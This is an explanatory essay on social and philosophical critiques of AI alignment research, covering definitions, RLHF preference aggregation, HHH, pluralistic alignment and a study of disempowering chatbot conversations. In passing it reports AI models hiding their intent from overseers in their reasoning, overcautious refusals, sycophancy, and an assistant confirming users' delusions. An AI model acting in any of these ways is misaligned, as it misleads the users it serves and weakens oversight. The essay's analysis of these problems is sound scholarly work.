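# Critiques of AI Alignment Research from Social Theory and the Philosophy of Technology

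## What alignment research is and what its social critics object to

AI alignment research is work on making artificial intelligence systems act in line with what their developers, users or society intend or value. Some of this work is on the chatbots that companies sell, which have to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Other researchers study how people could keep more capable future systems from deceiving them or taking control. Both kinds of work have drawn criticism from social theorists, philosophers of technology, and scholars in science and technology studies (STS). STS emerged as a field in the 1980s and examines how social, political and cultural values affect research and how the resulting technology changes society.

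*Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a conference paper on the rival meanings of "alignment", traces the phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016, when researchers worried about an AI takeover began to use it. Academics and industry researchers picked it up over the following years. By 2022, OpenAI's researchers, writing about InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, were calling language models "not aligned with their users" because the models produced untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text. The word has since covered both these faults and the very different problem of an AI takeover.

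### Competing definitions

Paul Christiano's definition of alignment is the narrowest in wide use. He proposes that an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants, which is usually called intent alignment. If an assistant buys apples for its user because it believes she likes them, when she actually prefers oranges, it has made a mistake but is still aligned. Better information would improve the assistant without making it more aligned. Christiano also deliberately leaves out the question of what people ought to want, to isolate the part of the problem he considers most urgent.

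The definition does not specify who the person is. In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, Christiano identifies the person as the system's designer; elsewhere he refers to its operator. A designer and a user can want very different things from the same chatbot, and much of the social criticism starts from that difference.

Other researchers define alignment as agreement with human values, which is more demanding because someone has to specify those values. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, object that the word "alignment" makes this look easy, like lining up two well-defined edges. People's goals, interests, stated preferences and the preferences revealed by their behaviour can all conflict. Individual preferences also do not combine neatly into a collective one. And people who have long been deprived may learn to expect little,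 which philosophers call preference adaptation, so a system can satisfy their preferences and still serve them badly.

A third usage, which Jha and colleagues call "social judiciousness", measures systems against the social good. A system is misaligned in this sense if its outputs, in the settings where people deploy it, create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable trends in society. Christiano's definition concerns a machine and its motives, whereas this one concerns a sociotechnical system, meaning the technology together with the people, institutions and incentives around it. A recommender system that maximises clicks does exactly what its designers want, but if it also breeds addiction or polarisation, it is misaligned by this standard. The remedy may be to change the company's business model rather than its software.

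Jha and colleagues argue that these three goals compete, rather than being versions of a single goal. For example, anyone worried about misinformation should welcome research that reduces hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods fluently. Someone worried about takeover may not, because it also makes the model more competent, and a more competent model with bad aims is better placed to scheme against its overseers. The argument is conceptual, and the conflict is plausible but of unknown size, because they leave it to future experiments to measure how often such interventions increase the capacity to scheme.

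### Two bodies of work under one name

Critics often write about "alignment" as one enterprise. It is more accurate to separate the training of commercial assistants from research on preventing catastrophe.

To build an assistant, a company takes a language model that has learned to continue text and trains it further until the answers suit the company and its customers. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes the model towards outputs that people rate more highly. Many developers summarize their goal as "helpful, honest, harmless" (HHH). The work succeeds when people find the assistant useful and it causes no scandal.

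Research on catastrophe instead addresses the fear that a future system will pursue its own goals and hide them until nobody can interfere. Christiano puts the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction at around 10–20 percent, and he gives this as his main reason for doing alignment research. He has little stake in how a chatbot talks about politics, but he worries that companies will use alignment techniques to make extremely cautious and inoffensive products, that users will come to hate those products, and that the public will then turn against alignment itself.

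The two efforts can even conflict. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and a developer may train a model so that this reasoning contains nothing objectionable. Jha and colleagues point to evidence that such training can teach a model to hide its intent, so the product looks better but overseers see less of what the model intends.

The separation has limits, though, and defenders of the field can rely on it too heavily, because both efforts draw on the same techniques. In *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, a reply to Christiano, Stephen Casper shares Christiano's worry about a backlash but rejects the general idea that work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects) is separate from near-term work. Christiano himself, answering comments on his post, grants that alignment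 may facilitate the applications people dislike, but insists that it is distinct from them. Critics can therefore look for techniques that moved from one project to the other. Sharing the word "alignment" doesn't make a researcher who studies deception in future systems answerable for a chatbot's manners, but sharing a technique might.

### Neutral tools and political artifacts

Philosophers of technology have argued for decades about whether a tool carries values or merely serves the values of whoever uses it. On the neutral-tool view, technologies are means to ends that come from elsewhere. Joseph Pitt, who defends this view, holds that technological products are dead matter and contain nothing that could bear a value. The view fits a familiar picture of engineering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* describes a process in which engineers translate a client's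 need into functional requirements, then specifications, then a blueprint. In this picture, engineers' reasoning starts from the requirements, after someone else has decided what the product is for.

Christiano thinks most political decisions about AI come after the technical work of alignment. Once alignment researchers solve the technical problem, developers decide whether their systems will produce sexual content or comment on current events, customers choose among the products, and legislators set the limits. He does not claim that AI is value-neutral in its effects, and as a researcher he makes one strong demand, that nobody should deploy a system with a significant risk of killing everyone.

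Most philosophers of technology reject the view that technology is a neutral tool, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Their main argument is that designers work towards goals, so the things they make are easy to use in some ways and awkward or impossible to use in others, and it is hard to see how such things could be neutral. Only a minority of engineering projects begin with a customer's wish for a particular artifact, and engineers define many of the tasks themselves.

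The best-known statement of the rival view is by the political theorist Langdon Winner. His *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) argues that we can judge machines by how they "embody specific forms of power and authority", as well as by their efficiency and side effects. Some technologies seem to require a certain kind of social order, or at least to suit it very well. The usual examples are nuclear power and railways, which appear to need authoritative central management. Other technologies are political only because of how particular people designed and deployed them. Both versions of the argument apply to AI. A critic might say that systems so expensive to train will always belong to a few very large owners, which leaves little room for a better design to help. Or she might say that a certain company picked training rules that suit its revenue, a problem that a better design could address.

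Technologies also influence the people who use them. Bruno Latour and, after him, Peter-Paul Verbeek call this mediation, meaning that a device changes how its users perceive their situation and which actions seem possible or desirable to them. Showing that an assistant changes its users in this way does not settle whether the change is objectionable. Philosophers commonly distinguish persuasion, which appeals openly to a person's judgment, from coercion, which narrows her options by threats or strong incentives, and place manipulation somewhere between them. One influential account defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a person's vulnerabilities, but its opponents reply that much manipulative web design is in plain view. The broader claim that tools are not neutral also leaves open whether a particular design is objectionable. Even a seat belt embodies values, so we still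 have to ask which values a design favours.

Social theory adds a concern with domination and with who owns what. In *Tracing Class and Capitalism in Critical AI Research*, Ericson, Dobbe and Lindgren adopt a list of what makes research "critical" in this tradition, which includes critique of domination and exploitation, of ideology, and of political economy. They searched a large database of academic literature in June 2023, filtered the 1,212 results by hand, and ended with the full text of 300 articles. Class-related words clustered in a distinct subfield, while race and gender appeared much more widely across the collection. Economic critique of AI is therefore more specialized than its prominence might suggest.

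Their search terms paired words such as "feminis\*", "marx\*" and "capitalis\*" with "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "data science", but did not include "alignment". Much of the scholarship that people cite against alignment research is about AI in general. A finding about AI in general, such as that it concentrates wealth, applies to alignment only if someone shows how the two are connected.

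### Three charges and four targets

Three charges recur in this criticism. The first, dependence, is that assistants trained to please people make them less able or willing to judge and act without help. The second, corporate power, is that alignment research strengthens the companies that own AI systems by making those systems controllable and saleable. The third, ideology, is that the field presents one group's interests, or one possible way of organizing society, as natural or universal, and passes off contestable beliefs about technology as neutral engineering.

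All three could be true of a system that met Christiano's definition perfectly. An assistant might try its hardest to do what its user wants and still gradually make her less capable. A designer seeking power would want a model that faithfully does what its designer wants. A critic would say this shows that the definition is too narrow. Christiano would answer that he never meant it to describe everything good.

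Critiques also differ in what they target, and the distinction matters. There are at least four targets. The first is the concept of alignment. Jessica Dai, in The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment*, asks who the "we" is when people speak of aligning AI with what we want, a question that would remain even if every technique worked. The second is the methods. If raters prefer flattering answers and training then amplifies flattery, the procedure is at fault. The third is the research community. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a contested term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work) to seven movements they label TESCREAL. Bristow and colleagues record a related complaint that the researchers come from a narrow band of elite institutions and affluent backgrounds, which shapes the problems they see.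 The fourth is how companies use the research, which they could change immediately without any new science.

Evidence against one of these often does not count against the others. An experiment showing that assistants flatter their users counts against a training method, but a defender of the concept can reply that flattery is a clear case of misalignment and that more research is therefore needed. Who paid for a laboratory may explain why its staff chose certain questions, but it does very little to show that their answers are wrong. The charge of corporate power is harder to separate in this way. Christiano's natural defence is to blame the company rather than the method, but that fails once the critic points out that the method gives the company its control over the product.

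### What would have happened otherwise

Each charge claims that alignment research causes some harm. Evaluating any of them therefore means asking by what steps the research leads to the harm, what evidence there is for each step, and what would have happened without the research.

The counterfactual is by far the hardest question to settle, as a long argument in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano's defence of his own work on RLHF, shows. One commenter argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and that its release amounted to something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano thought that ordinary supervised training on good sample dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He added that the public was going to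 discover how capable language models had become anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

Once Christiano and the commenter gave numbers, they disagreed less than they had seemed to. The commenter guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200–500 billion, which made the $10 billion 2–5 percent of the total, and Christiano readily accepted that figure. He estimated that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. The commenter estimated 8 to 16 weeks, arguing that this money would go more directly into AGI than most AI spending does and that the race might matter a great deal. These are all guesses, and they concern the release of a product. How much RLHF contributed to that product's success is another guess, which the commenter put at half or more.

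Sydney, Microsoft's chatbot for its Bing search engine, seemed to offer better evidence. It behaved so badly that the commenter called it economically unviable. If Microsoft had trained Sydney with the next best alternative to RLHF, then that alternative was not good enough for a commercial product, and RLHF had mattered a lot. This is about the closest the dispute comes to a natural experiment, but the account of how Microsoft trained Sydney was an outsider's guess.

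People on every side are tempted to pick the counterfactual that suits them. The same commenter recalled researchers who had defended their work on RLHF by arguing that it would probably not have happened without them, and who did not believe that it was clearing a path for commercial products. Their argument makes the research look more important. Christiano, by contrast, doubts that nobody else would have developed RLHF, which makes the side effects of the research look smaller. The essay *What just happened?*, a criticism from within the field, says that people can easily rationalise the impact of their research because so many alternative histories are available, and it calls the reasoning inside companies trying to build AGI "extremely motivated". Critics face the same temptation, since they can easily imagine that the offending products would not exist without alignment research.

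Some of them surely would. Christiano remarks that developers have cruder ways to change what a model does, and a commenter on his post gives an example. Stability AI delayed version 2.0 of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, to retrain it on data stripped of sexual content. The filter apparently removed many ordinary pictures of people too, the new version seemed worse at drawing people, and annoyed users began to think about training their own models. The company had imposed its policy by removing data, without using human feedback. A critic who blames alignment research for restrictive or self-serving AI products has to compare them with products like Stable Diffusion 2.0, as well as with a world in which the companies had nothing to sell.

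## How preference data come to stand for human values

Companies that make commercial assistants have long relied on people to compare two answers and pick one. Critics say that much is lost between those choices and the claim that a model shares "human values". Some of that loss happens in the arithmetic of training.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) describe the standard procedure in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. The developer starts with a language model it has already trained on good sample responses. Xiao and colleagues call this the reference model. Given a prompt, such as a request to suggest a drink, the model writes two answers, say coffee and tea, and a rater picks the one she prefers. The developer collects many of these choices. The public dataset that Xiao and colleagues used has 112,000 training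 examples.

Next, the developer trains a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score. Raters supply choices and never scores, so the developer needs an assumption that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

where r(A) and r(B) are the scores. Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores mean an even split among raters, and a wider gap means a more lopsided one. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

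Finally, the developer trains the language model to write answers that score highly. Pushed too far, this exploits the reward model's errors, so the developer subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. The size of the penalty depends on how far the new model's probabilities have moved, multiplied by a weight, β. A heavy weight keeps the model near its starting point, and a light one lets it chase the score. Mathematicians can write down the best possible result exactly:

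$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to the reference model's probability of giving it, multiplied by e raised to the ratio of the answer's score to the penalty weight.

### What happens to a 40 percent minority

If 60 of 100 raters prefer A to B, the gap between the two scores under the Bradley–Terry model is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. If the reference model was equally likely to give either answer and the penalty weight is 0.1, dividing the gap by 0.1 and exponentiating gives odds of about 58 to 1 in favor of A. The trained model therefore gives A about 98 percent of the time and B, which 40 percent of the raters preferred, about 2 percent of the time, even though the reward model recorded the split correctly.

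The result depends heavily on the penalty weight and the starting point. The table shows results from the same formula for other cases, all with 60 percent of raters preferring A.

| Penalty weight | Model gives A, if A and B start equal | Model gives A, if A starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 86% |

With no penalty at all, the best-scoring answer wins every time, and a majority of 51 to 49 is enough.

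Xiao and colleagues worry mainly about the right-hand column. At a weight of 1, a model with an even start reproduces the raters' split, but a model with a skewed start produces the majority's favourite only 14 percent of the time. They call the extreme case of this distortion "preference collapse". In experiments on two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, they found that the reference model usually favoured one of two random answers almost completely, while the reward model's preferences were much more spread out. They suspect that differences in length are partly responsible, because a language model assigns a long text a much lower probability than a short one. The distortion remains even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly, so hiring more raters can't remove it.

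This calculation describes the optimum, which real training may not reach. Xiao and colleagues accept that early stopping reduces the distortion, though the training target is still wrong. Whether the lost 40 percent matters also depends on the question. If the prompt is an arithmetic problem and 40 percent of raters chose a wrong answer, a model that gives the right one 98 percent of the time is a success. If the question is whether a joke is offensive, the model gives the majority's view just as often, and probably nobody at the company decided that it should. The reward model also cannot distinguish 60 people who firmly want A and 40 who firmly want B from 100 people who all find the choice close to a toss-up, because both groups produce the same reward gap of 0.405.

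### When a model does the rating

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly have a language model do the rating. In *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024) describe a rating model that receives instructions, a text and two summaries of it, followed by the words "Preferred Summary=". Whatever the model writes next counts as its choice. They cite an estimate that this costs a tenth as much as human rating. In Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, the developer also writes principles for the model to apply. In one prompt, Anthropic asks the model which response is less harmful and tells it to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would more likely say.

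When a model supplies the preferences instead of people, the later mathematics can stay the same, but the numbers mean something different. A 60/40 split among people reflects a disagreement in some population, however badly the developer sampled it. When a model picks A with 60 percent probability, the figure reflects its earlier training and the wording of its instructions. A defender could fairly say that written principles are an improvement, because outsiders can read and criticize them, whereas nobody can recover the private standards of a hundred anonymous raters. But this advantage doesn't extend to how the model interprets "wise" or "polite", which nobody wrote down.

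Some preferences recorded as human may also come from a model. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues point to reports that underpaid crowdworkers have an incentive to give their rating tasks to chatbots.

### What a preference leaves out

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think the trouble starts before anyone adds up the choices. They call the mainstream approach "preferentist" and break it into four theses:

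- People act, more or less, to satisfy their preferences as fully as possible.
- A rational agent maximizes expected utility, and developers should design AI systems to this standard.
- An AI system aligned with one person satisfies that person's preferences.
- An AI system aligned with many people satisfies their combined preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject or qualify all four claims. They begin their case against the first by pointing out that a preference contains little information. Mathematically, it is only an ordering of two options, which shows that a rater put A above B but not why. Philosophers call such a concept "thin". Honesty, humour and health are "thick" concepts, because calling something honest describes it as well as praising it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences out of thick concepts. A system that has learned only the orderings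 will therefore struggle to predict what someone would endorse in an unfamiliar case.

People also cannot always rank their options. Their example is a person who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say which is better, yet unwilling to call them equally good. A reward model gives every answer a single number, so it cannot represent her position.

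Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that standard RLHF with many raters is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points according to its place in each voter's ranking. This creates a further problem, because even a fair vote can fail to show how a model should behave. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that could write out copyrighted short stories, but that is poor evidence that the company ought to build one. Likewise, if most raters don't notice an antisemitic trope, a majority vote will count it as harmless.

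Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that raters mostly do not report what they themselves want, which weakens cruder versions of this critique. Raters instead judge by the standard the developer gives them, such as which answer is more helpful, is more truthful, or follows the instructions better. The data are therefore evidence about what makes a good assistant, and the phrase "aligned with human preferences" misdescribes them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also see nothing inherently wrong with learning a reward for narrow tasks such as travel planning or maths homework, where people readily trade one consideration against another.

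They want developers to make these standards explicit. Each AI system would follow norms suited to its role, and everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate those norms. A good general assistant, for example, would recognize that some choices are hard and help the person decide, without pretending to know which option is best. This is more realistic than building a single machine to satisfy humanity's combined preferences, but much of the difficulty remains in negotiating the norms. Whether public participation could settle them is a separate question.

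### The tensions within "helpful, honest, harmless"

Developers already have a standard for the assistant's role, which is to be helpful, honest and harmless (HHH). The Anthropic researchers who proposed it in 2021 explained that the three words were "simple and memorable" and seemed to cover most of what people want from an aligned AI. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) read the public documentation for six families of models from five companies and found that all of them still organized alignment around helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. The documents often left it unclear who had chosen these objectives and rarely explained which should take priority when they conflicted. He examined only what the companies had published by September 2025, so some may have had internal rules for such conflicts.

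Helpfulness and harmlessness can easily conflict. An assistant that helps with everything will help with harmful requests, while an overly cautious one may refuse to explain how to "kill a Linux process", which only means closing a program. Anthropic's researchers responded by training the model to explain its refusals, but Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues doubt that explaining a refusal makes it helpful. They see a similar conflict between helpfulness and honesty. An assistant that chats like a person and says "I'm sorry" is easier to use, but it also suggests an emotional life that, in their view, current models lack. Raters also tend to like agreement, which encourages sycophancy.

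Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues object that asking for the "less harmful" of two answers implies a tolerance for harm. But any comparison has this form, and a rater choosing between two harmless answers tolerates no harm. Their objection about definitions is stronger. In a 2022 paper, Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues argue produces inconsistent ratings and dilutes ethical standards. They also argue that workers will guess what their largely American, or at least Western, employers want, so a globally diverse workforce may not supply globally diverse values. These two arguments are in tension, because workers who all guessed the same employer's wishes would give fairly consistent ratings. Both could be partly true, but finding out would require comparing the same workers' private opinions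 with their paid ratings, which Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues don't do.

They conclude that purely technical work cannot achieve value alignment, because values vary between communities and people constantly renegotiate them. They don't dispute that RLHF has improved language models in various ways.

### "Alignment" as an empty signifier

In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) compare "alignment" to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a word without a fixed meaning that unites people because each group can give it its own. Laclau thought that this emptiness helps to keep a dominant group in power. Hardly anyone objects to aligning AI with human values, but people who accept the phrase may agree on little else.

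However, a team that collects data soon has to give the word a meaning. It must decide what to ask raters about and who defines the terms, and these decisions affect which values, and whose, the data represent. Kirk and colleagues distinguish these decisions in two ways. A team can ask about something broad, such as which answer is better, or about specific traits, such as honesty. It can also prescribe a definition in detailed guidelines or leave the definition to the raters, which they call the descriptive approach. OpenAI's guidelines on political bias in ChatGPT were specific and prescriptive. Anthropic's request for "helpful" and "harmless" answers was specific and descriptive, because it let crowdworkers decide what those words meant.

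The choice determines how a team should treat disagreement between raters, which is an error to reduce in a prescriptive project but may be what the team wants to measure in a descriptive one. Developers do not always keep the two kinds of project separate. Kirk and colleagues quote an early paper on RLHF for language models that calls the evaluation of summaries subjective and, on the same page, discusses averaging away the "noise" in the labels. The 60/40 example shows that a company can invite its raters to differ and then train on their answers with a procedure that turns a 60/40 split into 98/2.

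Kirk and colleagues make the modest request that developers say what kind of data they are collecting and why. They don't show that the vagueness of "alignment" keeps anyone in power, so on their evidence Laclau's claim about power remains an analogy.

### How common the substitution is

All of this would matter less if researchers usually explained what they meant by values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (August 2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues tried to measure how often they do. They started from four heavily cited "seed" papers: the 2017 paper on deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, Anthropic's 2021 paper on HHH, its 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, and OpenAI's InstructGPT paper. They then gathered 576 papers from 2016–24 that cite the seeds, discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Five of the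 co-authors served as annotators, and two of them read each paper and answered 13 questions about it. The table shows their main findings and how often the annotators agreed.

| What the papers did | Share of papers | Annotators agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Did not define or describe values | 79% | 75% |
| Used preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% |
| Named no group whose values count | 91% | 80% |
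| Treated values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Used utility maximization | 87% | 84% |
| Described values thinly | 66% | 53% |
| Treated values as static | 53% | 51% |

Only 9 percent of the papers based values on principles, and 3 percent gave what the annotators considered a thick description. Smart and colleagues also describe a trend they call "alignment without humans", in which researchers treat people as too costly, slow or unreliable to consult, and use language models or simulated people instead.

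The last two rows of the table deserve little weight. The annotators agreed on "thin" against "thick" only 53 percent of the time, so the 66 percent figure may depend more on who read which paper than on the papers themselves. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85 percent, but the rates they list for individual questions average about 70 percent. They also report that 29 of the 94 papers stated how many raters took part and that 77 percent of the papers with human raters did not, which is inconsistent. If those 29 papers were the remaining 23 percent, about 126 papers would have had human raters, more than the whole sample.

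The choice of seed papers is a bigger problem. All four are about learning from feedback or preferences, and researchers who cite them are likely to work on that too. This sampling almost guarantees a high rate of papers that use preferences to stand for values. Smart and colleagues say that the 87 percent for utility maximization is unsurprising, since it is built into RLHF. Their numbers describe the best-known RLHF papers up to 2024, and we can infer little from them about research on deception or on how to inspect a model's internal workings. The sampling affects the 79 and 91 percent figures less, because a researcher who cites a paper on feedback can still define values or name the people whose values she means.

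A paper on fitting reward models more accurately may still reasonably leave the question of what human values are to others. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, one of the four seeds, states that its method aligns the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the company's labelers and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". Smart and colleagues quote this passage but also maintain that anyone who adopts preference optimization is committed to a view of values as individual, static and utility-maximizing. That claim is too strong, since an engineer can fit a Bradley–Terry model because it works well enough, without holding that view. Smart and colleagues are more persuasive when they worry that if researchers always leave the definition of values to others, the defaults will become standard practice across the field without anyone having defended them.

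### Training that keeps disagreement

Alignment researchers have also noticed that minority preferences can disappear. Work on pluralistic alignment tries to build systems that accommodate diverse values and viewpoints. Xiao and colleagues propose a technical fix called preference matching, which replaces the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety in the model's answers. A model trained perfectly on this objective gives each answer with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. If 60 percent of raters prefer answer A and 40 percent prefer answer B, the model gives A 60 percent of the time, regardless of where it started.

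The first version of Xiao and colleagues' matching method went badly wrong on OPT-1.3B. Most possible strings of text are meaningless, and a reward for variety encourages a model to produce them. The model's perplexity, a standard measure where a low value generally indicates good text, was about 2,344, against roughly 7 for ordinary RLHF. Xiao and colleagues then applied the matching only to answers that the reference model already considered reasonably likely. This reduced the mismatch between the language model and the reward model, on their own measure where zero is perfect, from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. More than half of the mismatch remained in both models, which are small.

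Matching the distribution of raters' preferences is also only sometimes desirable. If a tenth of raters prefer an answer containing false medical advice, a perfectly matched model will give that answer a tenth of the time. The model also picks answers at random regardless of who is asking, so if 60 percent of raters prefer coffee, a tea drinker will still get coffee 60 percent of the time.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss several other proposals, which try to make the answer depend on the person or the situation. Developers can train a separate reward model for each value and weight the models differently in different contexts. They can recruit raters from the groups that a harmful answer would affect most, on the grounds that these groups are owed priority or know more about the harm. Or they can give decisive weight to whoever objects most strongly. These methods require someone to make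 an ethical choice, such as who counts as most affected, but the choice is visible.

Smart and colleagues argue that even recent pluralistic work remains rooted in orthodox economics. This is true of preference matching, which still takes the reward model's scores as its target, but less obviously true of choosing raters because they bear the harm. Smart and colleagues would prefer to draw on anthropology, including David Graeber's idea that value is how people represent the importance of their own actions to themselves. They recommend that future researchers make such ideas usable in AI, but they do not yet have a training method to compare with the ones they criticize.

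### Avoiding catastrophe without settling values

Researchers who work on catastrophic risks from AI give a different reply, that their problem does not depend on whose values prevail. An appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, includes the phrase "No need to solve human values". Burns and colleagues assume that developers can align a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid "egregiously catastrophic outcomes" without first answering hard philosophical questions about values and how to combine them. Smart and colleagues quote the phrase as an example of the field's habit of taking values for granted. Burns and colleagues list it as a working assumption and don't argue for it, and they say that the assumptions on their list are not necessarily valid and need testing.

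People who split 60/40 over a joke would agree much more about whether a program should contain a hidden backdoor. The abilities that Burns and colleagues hope to draw out of a superhuman model include judging whether a statement is true, whether behaviour faithfully follows a user's instruction, and whether code is safe to run. These questions mostly have answers that don't depend on the asker's culture.

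"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" argues that RLHF is limited by the competence of human raters. Even a perfectly diverse panel couldn't usefully rate a million lines of extremely complicated code. The paper studies this problem by using weak models in place of human raters and training stronger models on their labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two. Results were particularly poor when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, and the paper concludes that simple RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

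The reply works well for the worst outcomes but gets weaker as outcomes become less extreme. Burns and colleagues also want to know whether a behaviour risks people's lives or well-being "in important ways", and people disagree about what is important. Nor does the reply help a company that sells an assistant on the strength of its values. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because the company claimed that Constitutional AI is value-aligned, which they say nobody had independently evaluated. The Parliament was buying a tool to answer questions about its own history. Disputes about those answers are likely to be over emphasis and wording, where it matters a good deal whose preferences the model learned.

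## User dependence on assistants trained for approval

Raters can say which of two answers they prefer, but not how either would affect them over a year of use. Critics who say that alignment research makes people dependent start from this limitation. They argue that ratings reward whatever pleases people at the moment, so training makes the model agreeable and quick to finish any task. People trust such an assistant and use it more, so they get less practice at working and thinking alone. Their skill and judgment then weaken, which gives them even more reason to ask for help. Each step in this argument is testable, but the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

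### A finished answer and a lesson

Suppose a new bookkeeper's accounts are out by £270, and she asks an assistant to find the mistake. The assistant could tell her that she typed 360 instead of 630 for the March rent, and give her a corrected table. Or it could point out that 270 is divisible by 9, as the difference always is when someone swaps two digits, and suggest that she look for an entry where she might have swapped them.

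The bookkeeper has a deadline, so she rates the finished table above the lesson. If 70 percent of raters agree with her, and the model was equally likely to give either response before training, the RLHF formula from the previous section with a penalty weight of 0.1 gives odds of nearly 4,800 to 1 in favor of the table, so the trained model will practically never coach anyone. The bookkeeper will then have to ask again next month, when the lesson would probably have let her find the error herself in a few minutes.

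Nobody in this example is at fault. The finished answer is accurate and is what she asked for. By Christiano's definition, the assistant is aligned with her. If she is only covering for a colleague that afternoon, she may even be right to prefer the table. Whether it harms her depends on whether she wants to be able to do the job herself, which her rating doesn't measure.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, divide preferences into layers: immediate wants, practical goals, longer commitments to being a certain kind of person, and abstract values. The bookkeeper's rating reflects her immediate wish to be finished. Her ambition to become a good accountant belongs to another layer, which no one asked her about. They add that people's preferences change through what they do and the tools they use, so after a year of receiving corrected tables, she may no longer care whether she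 can find the errors herself. They support this general claim with decades of psychology research, most of which predates chatbots.

Critics often conflate dependence with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear when that departs from the truth or from good advice. The bookkeeper's assistant is not sycophantic, because it fixes the errors in her accounts rather than telling her they look great. A more honest model would flatter users less, but it would still correct their accounts, so they could still come to depend on it.

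### Disempowerment in real conversations

The largest body of evidence on how assistants affect people's judgment comes from Anthropic, which sells the assistant Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain were both at Anthropic when they wrote it.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. It is seldom clear from a transcript what someone's values are, so they mostly measured whether a conversation could plausibly disempower the user. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. It also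 rated conditions that might make harm more likely, such as a user's vulnerability.

| What the model looked for | What counts as severe | Share of conversations rated severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 0.076% |
| Distorted value judgments | The user systematically hands over moral judgment | 0.01–0.076% |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions across her life | 0.01–0.076% |
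| Vulnerability | The user is in acute crisis or unsafe | About 0.3% |

These rates are low partly because around 40 percent of the conversations involved using Claude to write software, and fewer than 1 percent of those had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. The share was about 8 percent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 percent in those about health. Sharma and colleagues also point out that, at the rates they found, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs.

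In the worst conversations, people believed they were under surveillance, and Claude told them this was "CONFIRMED" and treated technical glitches as proof. More ordinary cases involved love and family. People asked Claude what to text a partner, sent what it wrote, and came back for the next message. Claude also called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side. Most of these users had asked for a judgment or exact wording, and few objected to what Claude gave them.

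Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048 percent of conversations, a user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 percent, a user had acted against their own values, often by sending a message they later regretted. Some of these users wrote, "It wasn't me." Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice have no particular reason to go back and tell it.

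The measurements are rough. Opus 4.5 came within one level of the human rating more than 95 percent of the time, but this standard is lenient on a four-level scale. A model that always confused moderate cases with severe ones would meet it. A model from the same family also wrote many of the conversations. And since Sharma and colleagues could see only one conversation at a time, they could not track whether anyone became dependent over months.

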